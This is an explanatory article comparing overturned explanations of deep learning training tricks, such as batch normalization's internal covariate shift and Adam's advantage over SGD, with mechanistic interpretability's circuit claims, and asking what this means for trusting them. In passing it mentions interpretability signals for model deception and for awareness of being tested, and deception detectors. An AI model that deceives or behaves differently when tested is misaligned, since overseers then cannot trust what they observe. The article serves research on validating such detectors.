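# What overturned explanations of training tricks teach about trusting mechanistic interpretability claims

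## What does it mean to explain a training method or a circuit?

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's language models and image recognisers, has many methods for training neural networks that plainly work. For a number of these methods, the first published explanation of why they work turned out to be wrong or only partly right. A neighbouring field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain what goes on inside a trained network. Some of its claims matter for safety because they concern internal signs of deception or of a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Explanations in the two fields have much the same logical form, so failures in one might be informative about the other.

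### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, or a numerical code for the words of a prompt) and returns another list, such as a score for every word that might come next. It computes this output in *layers*. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result is a list of numbers called the layer's *activations*, and each position in that list is a *neuron*. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

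Training starts from weights that are mostly random. The *loss* is one number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. Calculus gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little; the full list of these rates is the *gradient*. A *gradient step* moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

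Calculating the gradient over all the training data at every step would take too much computation, so each step uses a new small random sample, called a *batch*. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, is the formula above. Adam, a very common alternative, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and uses them to rescale the steps, so that consistently huge gradients don't produce huge steps.

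A *training trick* is a method that engineers add to this procedure because it improves speed, stability or results. Batch normalization rescales a layer's activations so that each neuron has a standard mean and spread across the current batch. Learning-rate warmup starts with very small steps and increases their size over the early part of training. Few people doubt that these tricks often help, but the explanations of why they help are less certain.

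### Explanations with a middle term

In most explanations of training tricks, method A improves outcome C by changing some quantity B, called the *mediator*. For example, according to its inventors, batch normalization speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in a layer's inputs as the layers before it change.

An explanation of the form "A improves C by changing B" contains three claims: that A changes B, that B affects C, and that most of the improvement in C comes from the change in B. The first two can be true while the third is false. For example, a drug may lower blood pressure, and lower blood pressure may prevent strokes, but nearly all of the drug's benefit may come from thinning the blood.

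A little notation makes the third claim precise. Let C(a, b) be the outcome with the method on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) and the mediator at level b, and let B₁ and B₀ be the levels that the mediator reaches by itself with the method on and off. Then

total gain = C(1, B₁) − C(0, B₀)

gain through the mediator = C(1, B₁) − C(1, B₀)

Suppose a trick raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. A researcher leaves the trick on, forces the mediator B back to its old level, and sees accuracy fall to 79%. The path through B then accounts for one of the ten points gained, even if the trick does change B and B does affect accuracy. The experiment requires a B that researchers can both measure and set, which is often difficult with training tricks.

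An explanation counts as *refuted* when a direct test contradicts it, and as *narrowed* when it proves true only in some settings or as one factor among several. It is *contested* while researchers still dispute it. It has *survived* if it passed tests it could have failed.

### A circuit claim

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. It breaks reverse engineering, the field's main approach, into three steps: take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. The result is often a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour.

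*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the sentence from its training data.

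The team first trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model. It had 30 million *features*, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. The team traced which features drove which on this prompt and grouped them by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "capital". The resulting diagram describes the stand-in, so they intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed Texas and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

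This explanation has the same method-mediator-outcome form, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves describe the completion as "mediated" by a Texas step. A is the word Dallas in the prompt, B is the activity of the Texas features, and C is the answer Austin. Suppressing Dallas supports the link from A to B, and swapping Texas for California supports the link from B to C. The evidence for the third claim is thinner. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut, and a successful swap shows that the Texas features can change the answer, but not how much of the model's ordinary preference for Austin depends on them.

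The finding has some independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same circuit in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its raw neurons instead of trained features. An automatic search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into six groups matching the earlier diagram. The matching labels are weak evidence, since the researchers knew what they were looking for. The interventions are stronger evidence. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group produced capitals of other states.

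Such a clean case may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

### The tools

*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. (In papers on training, an "ablation study" instead removes one ingredient of a method and trains again.) The simplest variant writes in zeros, but zero has no special meaning for most components and can push the network into a state it never normally reaches. Mean ablation writes in the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation writes in its value from some other input. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, these two variants delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt in the set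 asks for a state capital, mean ablation can leave a component that signals "the answer is a capital" nearly unchanged, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the component does nothing.

*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another, for example between a clean run on the Dallas prompt and a run with the key word altered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions. Copying from the altered run into the clean one shows which changes break the behaviour, and copying the other way shows which restore it. The results can differ. If two components carry the same information, breaking either alone may change nothing, while restoring either alone may be enough to recover the behaviour.

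A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a network's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it, which is the link from B to C. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that early probing studies often did not test this link causally.

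Probes need a concept chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and researchers turned to it because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. For an activation vector x it computes

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where W, b and c are learned numbers and g is a function that sets most entries to zero. A second step rebuilds x, imperfectly, from the few entries of f that remain. Mueller and colleagues class this method too as correlational: what a feature does in the network has to come from interventions. For these they use the *indirect effect*, the value of some output measure on a normal run minus its value after the researcher sets the mediator to a different level. That is the same subtraction as in the formula for training tricks.

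*Faithfulness* measures how much of a behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is out of action. With m for a score of the behaviour, the version that Arora and colleagues use is

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

One of their tasks is verb agreement, where m is the margin by which the model scores "are" above "is" after "The parents". If the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, and 4.2 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.8. On tasks of this kind, they got faithfulness close to 1 with about 200 neurons. The companion measure, *completeness*, replaces the circuit's margin in the numerator with the margin of the model without the circuit, and should be near 0.

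A high score does not guarantee a good explanation. The entire model, taken as its own circuit, scores exactly 1 and explains nothing, so a high score is informative only if the circuit is small. Even then, it does not show that the labels people attach to the parts are correct. Lin and Liu (2026) make the general point in *Position*: "Validation is not identification." They are concerned with *identifiability*, which is whether the observations fit only one explanation or fit several incompatible ones equally well.

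### Alchemy, and speculation in the guise of explanation

People have complained about explanations in deep learning since at least 2017, when Ali Rahimi compared the field to alchemy. He was accepting a test-of-time award that he and Ben Recht had won at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi was criticizing the field's growing reliance on tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly.

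Rahimi used batch normalization as his example. *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* (Grosse, 2021) quotes him asking whether the audience would like to understand why reducing internal covariate shift (B) speeds up gradient descent (C), see evidence that batch normalization (A) reduces it, and know what internal covariate shift is. These questions are about the link from B to C, the link from A to B, and the definition of B. Rahimi concluded, "It works amazingly well. But we know almost nothing about it."

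In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. He answered that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as when the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. This is hard to fault as a defence of using the tricks, but it does not defend a published explanation that is false.

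Grosse objects to the form of the explanation. On this view, asking why batch normalization helps is like asking a chemist what nitrogen does. Batch normalization has several effects, and which of them matter depends on the task, the optimizer and the architecture. Grosse even considers the inventors' original analysis very close to the modern understanding. If so, the error is mostly in the slogan people remember, that batch normalization works through a single mediator. The argument continues. Kolter (2024), in *Is this really science?*, offered a NeurIPS workshop "a lukewarm defense of alchemy".

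Lipton and Steinhardt made a more systematic complaint in July 2018. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* lists four bad habits in machine learning papers, the first of which is failing to separate explanation from speculation. Batch normalization is again the lead example. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that the original 2015 paper refers to reducing changes in the distribution of activations but never specifies how to measure such a change. The idea spread anyway, and another 2015 paper already called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimize.

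The two also criticize their own work. Steinhardt had co-written a paper claiming that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room, without an experiment that varied the dimension. They cite a better example, the paper that introduced dropout, a trick that randomly switches off neurons during training. That paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction at some length, but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation". They advise authors to ask whether they would rely on the explanation themselves to make a prediction or to get a system working.

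Lipton and Steinhardt report that some readers of their drafts thought a fast, noisy literature may make more progress than a slow, clean one, much as stochastic gradient descent tends to beat the exact version. They grant that this is a valid consideration, but think most of their standards take only a few extra days of work. We can't estimate a failure rate from their examples, because they deliberately chose them from their own papers and those of researchers they admire.

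They had already briefly criticized the word "interpretability", which Lipton complained in 2016 has no agreed meaning. Mueller and colleagues find that "mechanism" is used loosely too. In the literature on causality it means a chain from cause to effect, but in mechanistic interpretability it often means something vaguer.

The failure rate for explanations of training tricks does not carry over to interpretability. Interpretability claims are easier to test, because researchers can rerun a trained network thousands of times and change the proposed mediator directly, whereas each test of a rival account of a training trick may need a new training run. But with 30 million features to choose from, interpretability researchers also have far more candidate mediators, and far more chances to settle on one that merely fits. LeCun's defence is also less help here. Batch normalization speeds up training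 whatever the reason, and anyone can check that it does. A deception detector might also work for reasons nobody understands, but people want it for cases in which they cannot check the answer, and there they have little besides the explanation to rely on.

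## Why was batch normalization thought to work, and what showed otherwise?

Batch normalization treats each neuron separately. Suppose a neuron has the values x₁, …, xₘ for the m examples in a batch, with mean μ and variance σ². The method replaces each value as follows:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so training can set a different mean and spread, or even undo the normalization, if that lowers the loss.

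Suppose a neuron's raw values for a batch of four examples are 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the neuron passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If all the weights that feed this neuron are doubled, its raw values become 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean becomes 20 and the standard deviation becomes 10, so the normalized values stay the same. The overall size of the incoming weights no longer affects the output.

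### Internal covariate shift

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method and proposed an explanation for why it works. A layer in the middle of a network learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change at every gradient step, so it has to keep readjusting as the distribution of its inputs shifts. Statisticians call a change in a system's input distribution covariate shift, and Ioffe and Szegedy called the changes in activations caused by a network's own weight updates *internal covariate shift*.

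They also argued that the shift could stall learning in networks that used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), as many did at the time. The sigmoid is nearly flat when x is far from zero, so if updates to earlier layers push a neuron's input onto a flat part, its gradient almost vanishes. Holding the input's mean and variance steady should keep it where the curve is steep.

To show that batch normalization steadies the inputs to a layer, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons each to recognise handwritten digits, with and without the method. For one "typical" neuron in the last hidden layer, they plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of its input over 50,000 training steps. The percentiles were much steadier with batch normalization, and the normalized network was more accurate. This supports the claim that the method steadies inputs, though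 only for one neuron, and the result is not very surprising because the method sets the mean and variance of the inputs directly. Ioffe and Szegedy did not test whether the steadier inputs caused the better accuracy.

Ioffe and Szegedy had far stronger evidence that batch normalization works than for their explanation of why it works. Their image classifier, Inception, needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adding batch normalization cut this to 13.3 million steps, and raising the learning rate fivefold along with several other changes cut it to 2.1 million. With sigmoid activations, the normalized network reached 69.8%, while the unnormalized one never did better than chance. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that they had "verified" that reducing internal covariate shift makes such training possible, but the experiment shows only that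 batch normalization makes it possible.

Ioffe and Szegedy also mentioned other effects, including tolerance of higher learning rates and some protection against overfitting, and they left the precise effect on gradients to further study. But the simpler explanation, that batch normalization works by addressing covariate shift, spread. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) already treats covariate shift as a problem that Ioffe and Szegedy "identified", attributes batch normalization's gains to addressing it, and proposes another way to address it that does not depend on batch statistics.

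### The tests of 2018

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation directly. They first trained VGG, a standard image network, with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization sped up training and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the inputs to individual layers during training, the two networks looked only marginally different in stability.

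Next they kept batch normalization but made the layer inputs unstable by adding noise. After each normalization they multiplied every activation by a random factor and added a random offset. At each training step they drew a new typical factor between 1 and 1.25 and a new typical offset between −0.5 and 0.5 for each neuron, then varied both slightly from example to example. The layer inputs became less stable than those of a network without batch normalization, but the noisy network still trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization.

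This is close to the test that an explanation's third claim requires. When the mediator was back at its old level or worse, nearly all of the gain remained.

Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter. The result also shows that unstable inputs can seriously disrupt training without normalization, so batch normalization may still help by making a network tolerant of shift.

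Perhaps the mean and variance were the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore wrote a second definition, closer to the idea that each layer must readjust when earlier layers change. For layer i at step t, with L the loss and W₁, …, Wₖ the weights of the k layers, they compared two gradients on the same batch:

G = ∇_Wᵢ L(W₁ᵗ, …, Wₖᵗ)

G′ = ∇_Wᵢ L(W₁ᵗ⁺¹, …, Wᵢ₋₁ᵗ⁺¹, Wᵢᵗ, …, Wₖᵗ)

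internal covariate shift = ‖G − G′‖

G is the gradient used to update the layer, and G′ is the gradient the layer would have if all the earlier layers had already been updated. If the two differ greatly, the layer is adjusting to inputs that are about to change.

By this measure, VGG had about as much shift with batch normalization as without, and sometimes more. The team then tested a simpler case, a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, trained on artificial data. Each training step used the entire data set, which removed the randomness of small batches. This network had almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, G and G′ were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

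The measure is imperfect because it depends on how much the earlier layers change in one step, so a network that learns slowly can score low for that reason alone. Still, the network that trained better had more shift, whereas the original explanation predicted it would have less.

Finally, the team replaced the standard deviation in the formula with other measures of size, such as the average or largest absolute value. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization, although their layer inputs drifted more than those of the plain network.

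These results refute the popular version of the explanation, that steadier means and variances produce the gain. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original motivation "seems not to be a valid explanation", though it adds that thousands of equally vague claims appear every year.

### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different mediator. If the loss is a landscape over all possible weights, batch normalization makes the landscape smoother. They meant two things by this. The first is that the loss f changes less steeply, which mathematicians express with a *Lipschitz constant* K:

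|f(w₁) − f(w₂)| ≤ K‖w₁ − w₂‖

A smaller K means the loss can change less over a given distance. The second is the same condition applied to the gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, it remains accurate some way from the current weights, so the optimizer can safely take larger steps.

To measure this, the team paused VGG's training at various points, moved along the gradient by between half and four times the normal step, and recorded the loss and gradient at each distance. Without batch normalization, the loss varied widely across these distances, especially early in training. The change in the gradient differed by nearly a factor of 100 between the networks with and without batch normalization.

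They also proved a bound for a single layer. Let g be the list of m numbers that say how the loss would respond to a change in one neuron's value on each example, and let ḡ be their average. Then, for identical weights,

‖gradient with normalization‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − mḡ² − (g·x̂)²/m)

The first subtracted term is the part of g that would raise or lower all the examples together. The second is the part that would stretch or shrink them around their mean. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so neither contributes to the gradient. For the batch of four above and g = (3, 1, −1, 1), the bracket comes to 12 − 4 − 2.56 = 5.44, less than half the original 12. The factor in front reduces the gradient further when σ is larger than γ, which the team found was usually the case, and increases it when σ is smaller.

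This evidence is incomplete by the standard used to reject internal covariate shift. Santurkar and colleagues showed that batch normalization comes with a smoother loss surface, and they had good theoretical reasons to expect smoothness to help. But they did not keep batch normalization on and make the surface rough again. Their variants that normalized by other measures of size also smoothed the surface and trained well, which fits the explanation. However, those variants share other properties with batch normalization, such as cancelling the size of the incoming weights, and any of these might be why they trained well.

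Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) argued in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* that this kind of smoothing can improve gradient descent by at most a constant factor and cannot move it into a faster class of convergence. They also pointed out that the smoothing analysis covers only the most steeply curved direction at each point and holds γ and β fixed, although real networks learn them.

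*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported a more damaging result. In a simple bowl with curvature s, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.1, this limit is a curvature of 20. When networks train on the full data set at every step, their sharpness (the curvature in the steepest direction) tends to climb to about this limit and hover there. Both sharpness and the smoothness measure that Santurkar and colleagues had introduced behaved this way with and without batch normalization. In this setting, batch normalization did not make the path of training smoother.

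The experiment does not refute the smoothness explanation in general, because it used full-batch training and a particular architecture, while most networks train on small batches. But if the learning rate largely determines how sharp the loss surface becomes, as the experiment suggests, smoothness can hardly be the whole reason a network tolerates a high learning rate. The explanation is best described as contested.

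### Learning rates and other rivals

A simpler possible explanation is that batch normalization helps by allowing a higher learning rate. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Selman and colleagues (2018) trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image network in which each block adds its output to its input. Without batch normalization, the network needed a learning rate of 0.0001 and 2,400 passes through the data. The normalized network usually trained at a rate of 0.1 for 165 passes and was much more accurate. When trained on the same schedule as the unnormalized network, it did no better. A rate of 0.003 gave intermediate results.

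Here the researchers kept batch normalization on but returned the learning rate to its old level, and most of the gain disappeared. For this network, the claim that batch normalization works by permitting higher learning rates passed a test that could have refuted it. Ioffe and Szegedy had already seen a sign of this when a fivefold increase in learning rate that suited normalized Inception made the weights of plain Inception grow without limit.

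To explain why normalization permits higher learning rates, Bjorck and colleagues examined the unnormalized network and found that the means and variances of its activations grew almost exponentially with depth. A single large step could therefore make the output explode in a way that could not be predicted from the gradient. Batch normalization resets the scale of the activations at every layer. When the researchers normalized only near the network's output, they could use rates up to 0.03 and recovered more than two-thirds of the accuracy gain. When they updated the batch statistics only at every other step, so that a large step could go uncorrected, the highest usable rate was 0.01.

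Kohler and colleagues instead emphasised that batch normalization separates the direction of a weight vector from its length. The vector (3, 4), for instance, has direction (0.6, 0.8) and length 5. With batch normalization, the size of the incoming weights no longer matters, and γ controls the length instead. Kohler and colleagues proved that learning direction and length separately makes gradient descent converge much faster on some problems. Their strongest proofs assume normally distributed data and a specially chosen step size, so they show that the separation can help, but not how much it does in an ordinary network.

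In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith proposed that batch normalization biases the residual blocks that make up a ResNet towards the identity function, so that each block passes its input on almost unchanged at the start of training. If so, engineers should get the same benefit from other methods that do this without normalization. According to the literature review in *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), researchers removed batch normalization and either changed the starting weights or added a scaling parameter to each block, and they got results similar to normalized networks.

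These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A block that starts close to the identity adds little to the signal, so activations grow less with depth and training can take larger steps.

### What is left of covariate shift

Grosse still defends a version of internal covariate shift, starting from linear regression. If the input features have variance 1 but their mean vector m is far from zero, the loss curves very steeply in one direction, by about 1 + ‖m‖². With 1,000 features that each have a mean of 0.5, the curvature is 251 in that direction and about 1 in the others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steep direction, which makes learning slow in all the others. A layer of a neural network resembles a regression on the previous layer's activations, so activations with means far from zero should cause the same problem. Grosse cites two studies, from 2019 and 2020,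 that found such unusually steep directions in real networks. In the 2019 study, they disappeared with batch normalization.

The noise experiment seems to contradict this, because it put the offsets back without harming training. Grosse answers that the next layer's normalization removes them. If an offset is the same for every example in the batch, it adds the same amount to every example's weighted sum in the next layer, and subtracting the batch mean cancels it. The plain network has no such step, which would explain why the same noise kept the network from training.

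This is a good objection to reading the experiment as proof that shifts are harmless. It also fits the common practice of normalizing before the nonlinear function, which leaves the activations off-centre. But the cancellation is only partial, because the noise also rescaled neurons by different factors, varied between examples, and passed through a nonlinear function before the next normalization. In 2021, Grosse knew of no published paper with this explanation and suggested testing it rigorously as a class project.

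Grosse's version also differs from the 2015 account in attributing the harm to inputs that are far from zero, whether or not they move, rather than to inputs that keep moving. Grosse traces this idea to work by LeCun and others in 1991. Covariate shift therefore remains part of the explanation, but in a narrower form and as one factor among several.

Grosse adds a factor that the 2015 paper did not discuss. With batch normalization, each plain gradient step makes the weight vector w slightly longer, and the effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by ‖w‖². If w doubles in length, the effective rate falls to a quarter. Batch normalization therefore gradually lowers the effective learning rate during training, even if the engineer has not scheduled a decrease.

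### Transformers without normalization

Today's language models are transformers, and they mostly use methods related to batch normalization. Layer normalization computes the mean and spread over the activations of a single *token* (a word or piece of a word), and RMSNorm does the same without subtracting the mean. Neither depends on the other examples in a batch.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalizations against their inputs. In deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay in the nearly straight middle, while the normalization squashed the few extreme values. This shape resembles the function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends. So the team replaced each normalization with what they called Dynamic Tanh:

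DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

The formula contains no mean or variance, and α is a single learned number per layer. With α = 0.5, an input of 1 becomes about 0.46 and an input of 50 becomes almost exactly 1, before γ and β are applied.

It worked well in transformers. A mid-sized image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% with layer normalization. Language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, finished with training losses within 0.01 of those of matching models that used RMSNorm. However, the language models needed an extra scaling parameter and careful starting values for α.

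So a transformer can train well without any layer that computes activation statistics. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability paper, suggests that the main benefit of normalization might be squashing. Dynamic Tanh's success does not establish this, because two methods can reach the same result in different ways. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh and kept α, training collapsed, so squashing is essential to Dynamic Tanh. But they also found that α closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the activations, which means the network had learned a rough version of the scaling that normalization computes.

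We can learn even less about batch normalization from the results. When the team replaced it with Dynamic Tanh, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.9% in a ResNet and from 72.7% to 71.0% in a version of VGG, the family of networks that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

A follow-up gives a reason to doubt that the substitute and the original work in the same way. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched many S-shaped functions and chose erf, which raised the image transformer to 82.8% and matched layer normalization on a small language model. They also measured how well the finished models fitted their own training data. In all ten comparisons, the normalized model fitted best, erf came second and tanh third. If squashing were all that normalization contributes to optimization, the substitutes should have fitted the training data equally well.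 The erf models still did as well or better on new data, so their advantage seems to lie in generalization. The function doesn't need a strict ceiling either, since one that keeps growing slowly still reached 82.1%.

The old explanation persists in this work. Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping outputs centred on zero could reduce internal covariate shift, but in their experiments they compared accuracy and did not measure the shift. *SeeDNorm* (2025) also states that normalization speeds up training by keeping distributions stable. It objects that tanh makes gradients vanish for large inputs. Batch normalization was supposed to protect sigmoid networks from this problem, while Dynamic Tanh deliberately puts extreme values in the range where this happens.

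Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, found that the benefit of Dynamic Tanh depends on the amount of training data. In a language model with 64 million weights, Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss on held-out text by 27.3% after training on one million tokens, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. Verma's explanation is that squashing activations limits overfitting when data are scarce but hinders learning when they are plentiful. A cruder squashing function produced the same pattern, and an ordinary model with heavy dropout matched Dynamic Tanh's loss on the larger data set. The explanation is less successful at predicting when Dynamic Tanh helps. A rule based on how many activations reach the flat parts of tanh early in training was right in 75% of the cases used to calibrate it, but in only 50% when Verma applied it to a model size left out of the calibration. Raising α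 also reduced the penalty on the larger data set, so Zhu and colleagues' careful choice of α may explain some of the difference between their results and Verma's.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) argues that Dynamic Tanh does not control how the mean and variance of activations grow with depth, the same growth that Bjorck and colleagues had blamed for limiting learning rates. The paper proposes keeping tanh but setting its input range from each token's statistics, which restores part of what Dynamic Tanh had removed.

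## Why do explanations of optimizers and learning-rate warmup keep changing?

Engineers train most transformers with Adam because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually does much worse on them. On image networks such as ResNets, the gap is smaller, and SGD often does better. Few people dispute this pattern, but the explanation for it has changed several times.

Plain SGD subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight. In practice, "SGD" usually means SGD with momentum, which uses a running sum of recent gradients instead. For a single weight w with gradient gₜ at step t and learning rate η, the rule is

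mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + gₜ

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − ηmₜ

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: m̂ₜ is mₜ divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ, and v̂ₜ is vₜ divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ. As in batch normalization, ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.001. SGD moves the first weight 10,000 times as far as the second. On Adam's first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so both weights move by almost exactly η. Later, a weight moves less if its gradients keep changing sign, because positive and negative gradients cancel out in m but not in v.

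### Heavy-tailed noise

In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) attributed the performance gap between Adam and SGD to gradient noise, the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over all the training data. They measured the size of this noise in two untrained networks: ResNet50 on ImageNet, where SGD beats Adam, and BERT, a transformer for text, where Adam beats SGD. The errors clustered around a typical size in ResNet50, but in BERT a few were far larger than the rest, and the estimated variance had still not settled after nearly ten million samples.

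Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A single batch with an extreme gradient can make SGD take a very large step, whereas Adam limits the effect by dividing by a running measure of gradient size. The team proved that if the noise has infinite variance, SGD with a fixed learning rate fails to converge even on the simple function f(x) = x²/2. They also proved that *clipping*, which shrinks any gradient above a size limit, restores convergence.

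The evidence from real networks was a correlation across two cases that differ in data, architecture and much else. The paper's own results already cast doubt on the explanation, because clipping sped up SGD on BERT but did not close the gap with Adam. A new method that clips each weight's update separately did beat Adam. But it also adapts the step size to each weight, as Adam does, so its success does not show that freak batches were the problem.

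A direct test of the noise explanation is to remove the noise. In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on three language tasks and two image tasks with increasingly large batches, up to the full data set, which leaves no sampling noise. They retuned the learning rate at every batch size. If Adam won by coping better with noise, its lead should have shrunk. On the language tasks, its lead did not shrink and tended to grow, even when the team compared runs after similar numbers of steps. This refutes heavy-tailed noise as the main cause of the gap on these tasks, though the team acknowledges that noise may still affect training with small batches.

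The same experiments helped show which part of Adam matters. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, Adam becomes *sign descent*, which moves every weight by η in the direction that lowers the loss, however large or small its gradient. On full batches, sign descent with momentum closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, but on small batches it was sometimes worse than SGD. Equal-sized steps therefore seem to account for much of Adam's advantage over SGD, but this doesn't explain which features of language tasks make such steps useful.

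### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) proposed that Adam's advantage comes from learning rare words better. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share of the text even though each one seldom appears. When the team trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on all of them.

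A toy problem shows how this can happen. Each class i has its own weight wᵢ and loss ½πᵢwᵢ², where πᵢ is the class's frequency. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, wᵢ is (1 − ηπᵢ)ᵗ times its starting value. With η = 2, a class with frequency 0.5 reaches the minimum in one step, while a class with frequency 0.0005 still has 37% of the distance to go after 1,000 steps. A learning rate above 4 would make the common class diverge, so we can't raise it enough to make the rare class converge quickly. Sign descent doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a gradient by a small positive number leaves its sign unchanged.

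The team then deliberately created imbalance in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which both optimizers normally drive the loss to zero. They added about 10,000 rare classes by copying images and stamping a small barcode in the corner. Each new class had five examples, compared with about 5,000 for each original digit. Adam made progress on the rare half of the data, but gradient descent made almost none. A ResNet behaved similarly on a selection of ImageNet photographs that followed the 1/k pattern. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

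This is much better evidence than the comparison of BERT with ResNet50, because the team changed the proposed cause and kept the network the same. But it shows only that imbalance can produce a gap, not that it produces most of the gap in language models. The team does not claim that imbalance is the only cause, and notes that gradient descent can fit some heavily imbalanced data sets quickly.

### Batch size

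In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) instead looked for language models that SGD trains well. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. The table gives *perplexity* on held-out text, which is derived from the loss (lower is better). Batch sizes are in sequences of 512 tokens.

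| Batch size | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.77 | 30.76 |
| 256 | 28.20 | 33.08 |
| 1,024 | 29.36 | 65.94 |

With even smaller batches and long training, SGD beat Adam on a model with 410 million weights at batch size 8 and on one with a billion weights at batch size 16. This counts against the noise explanation, since small batches have the noisiest gradients.

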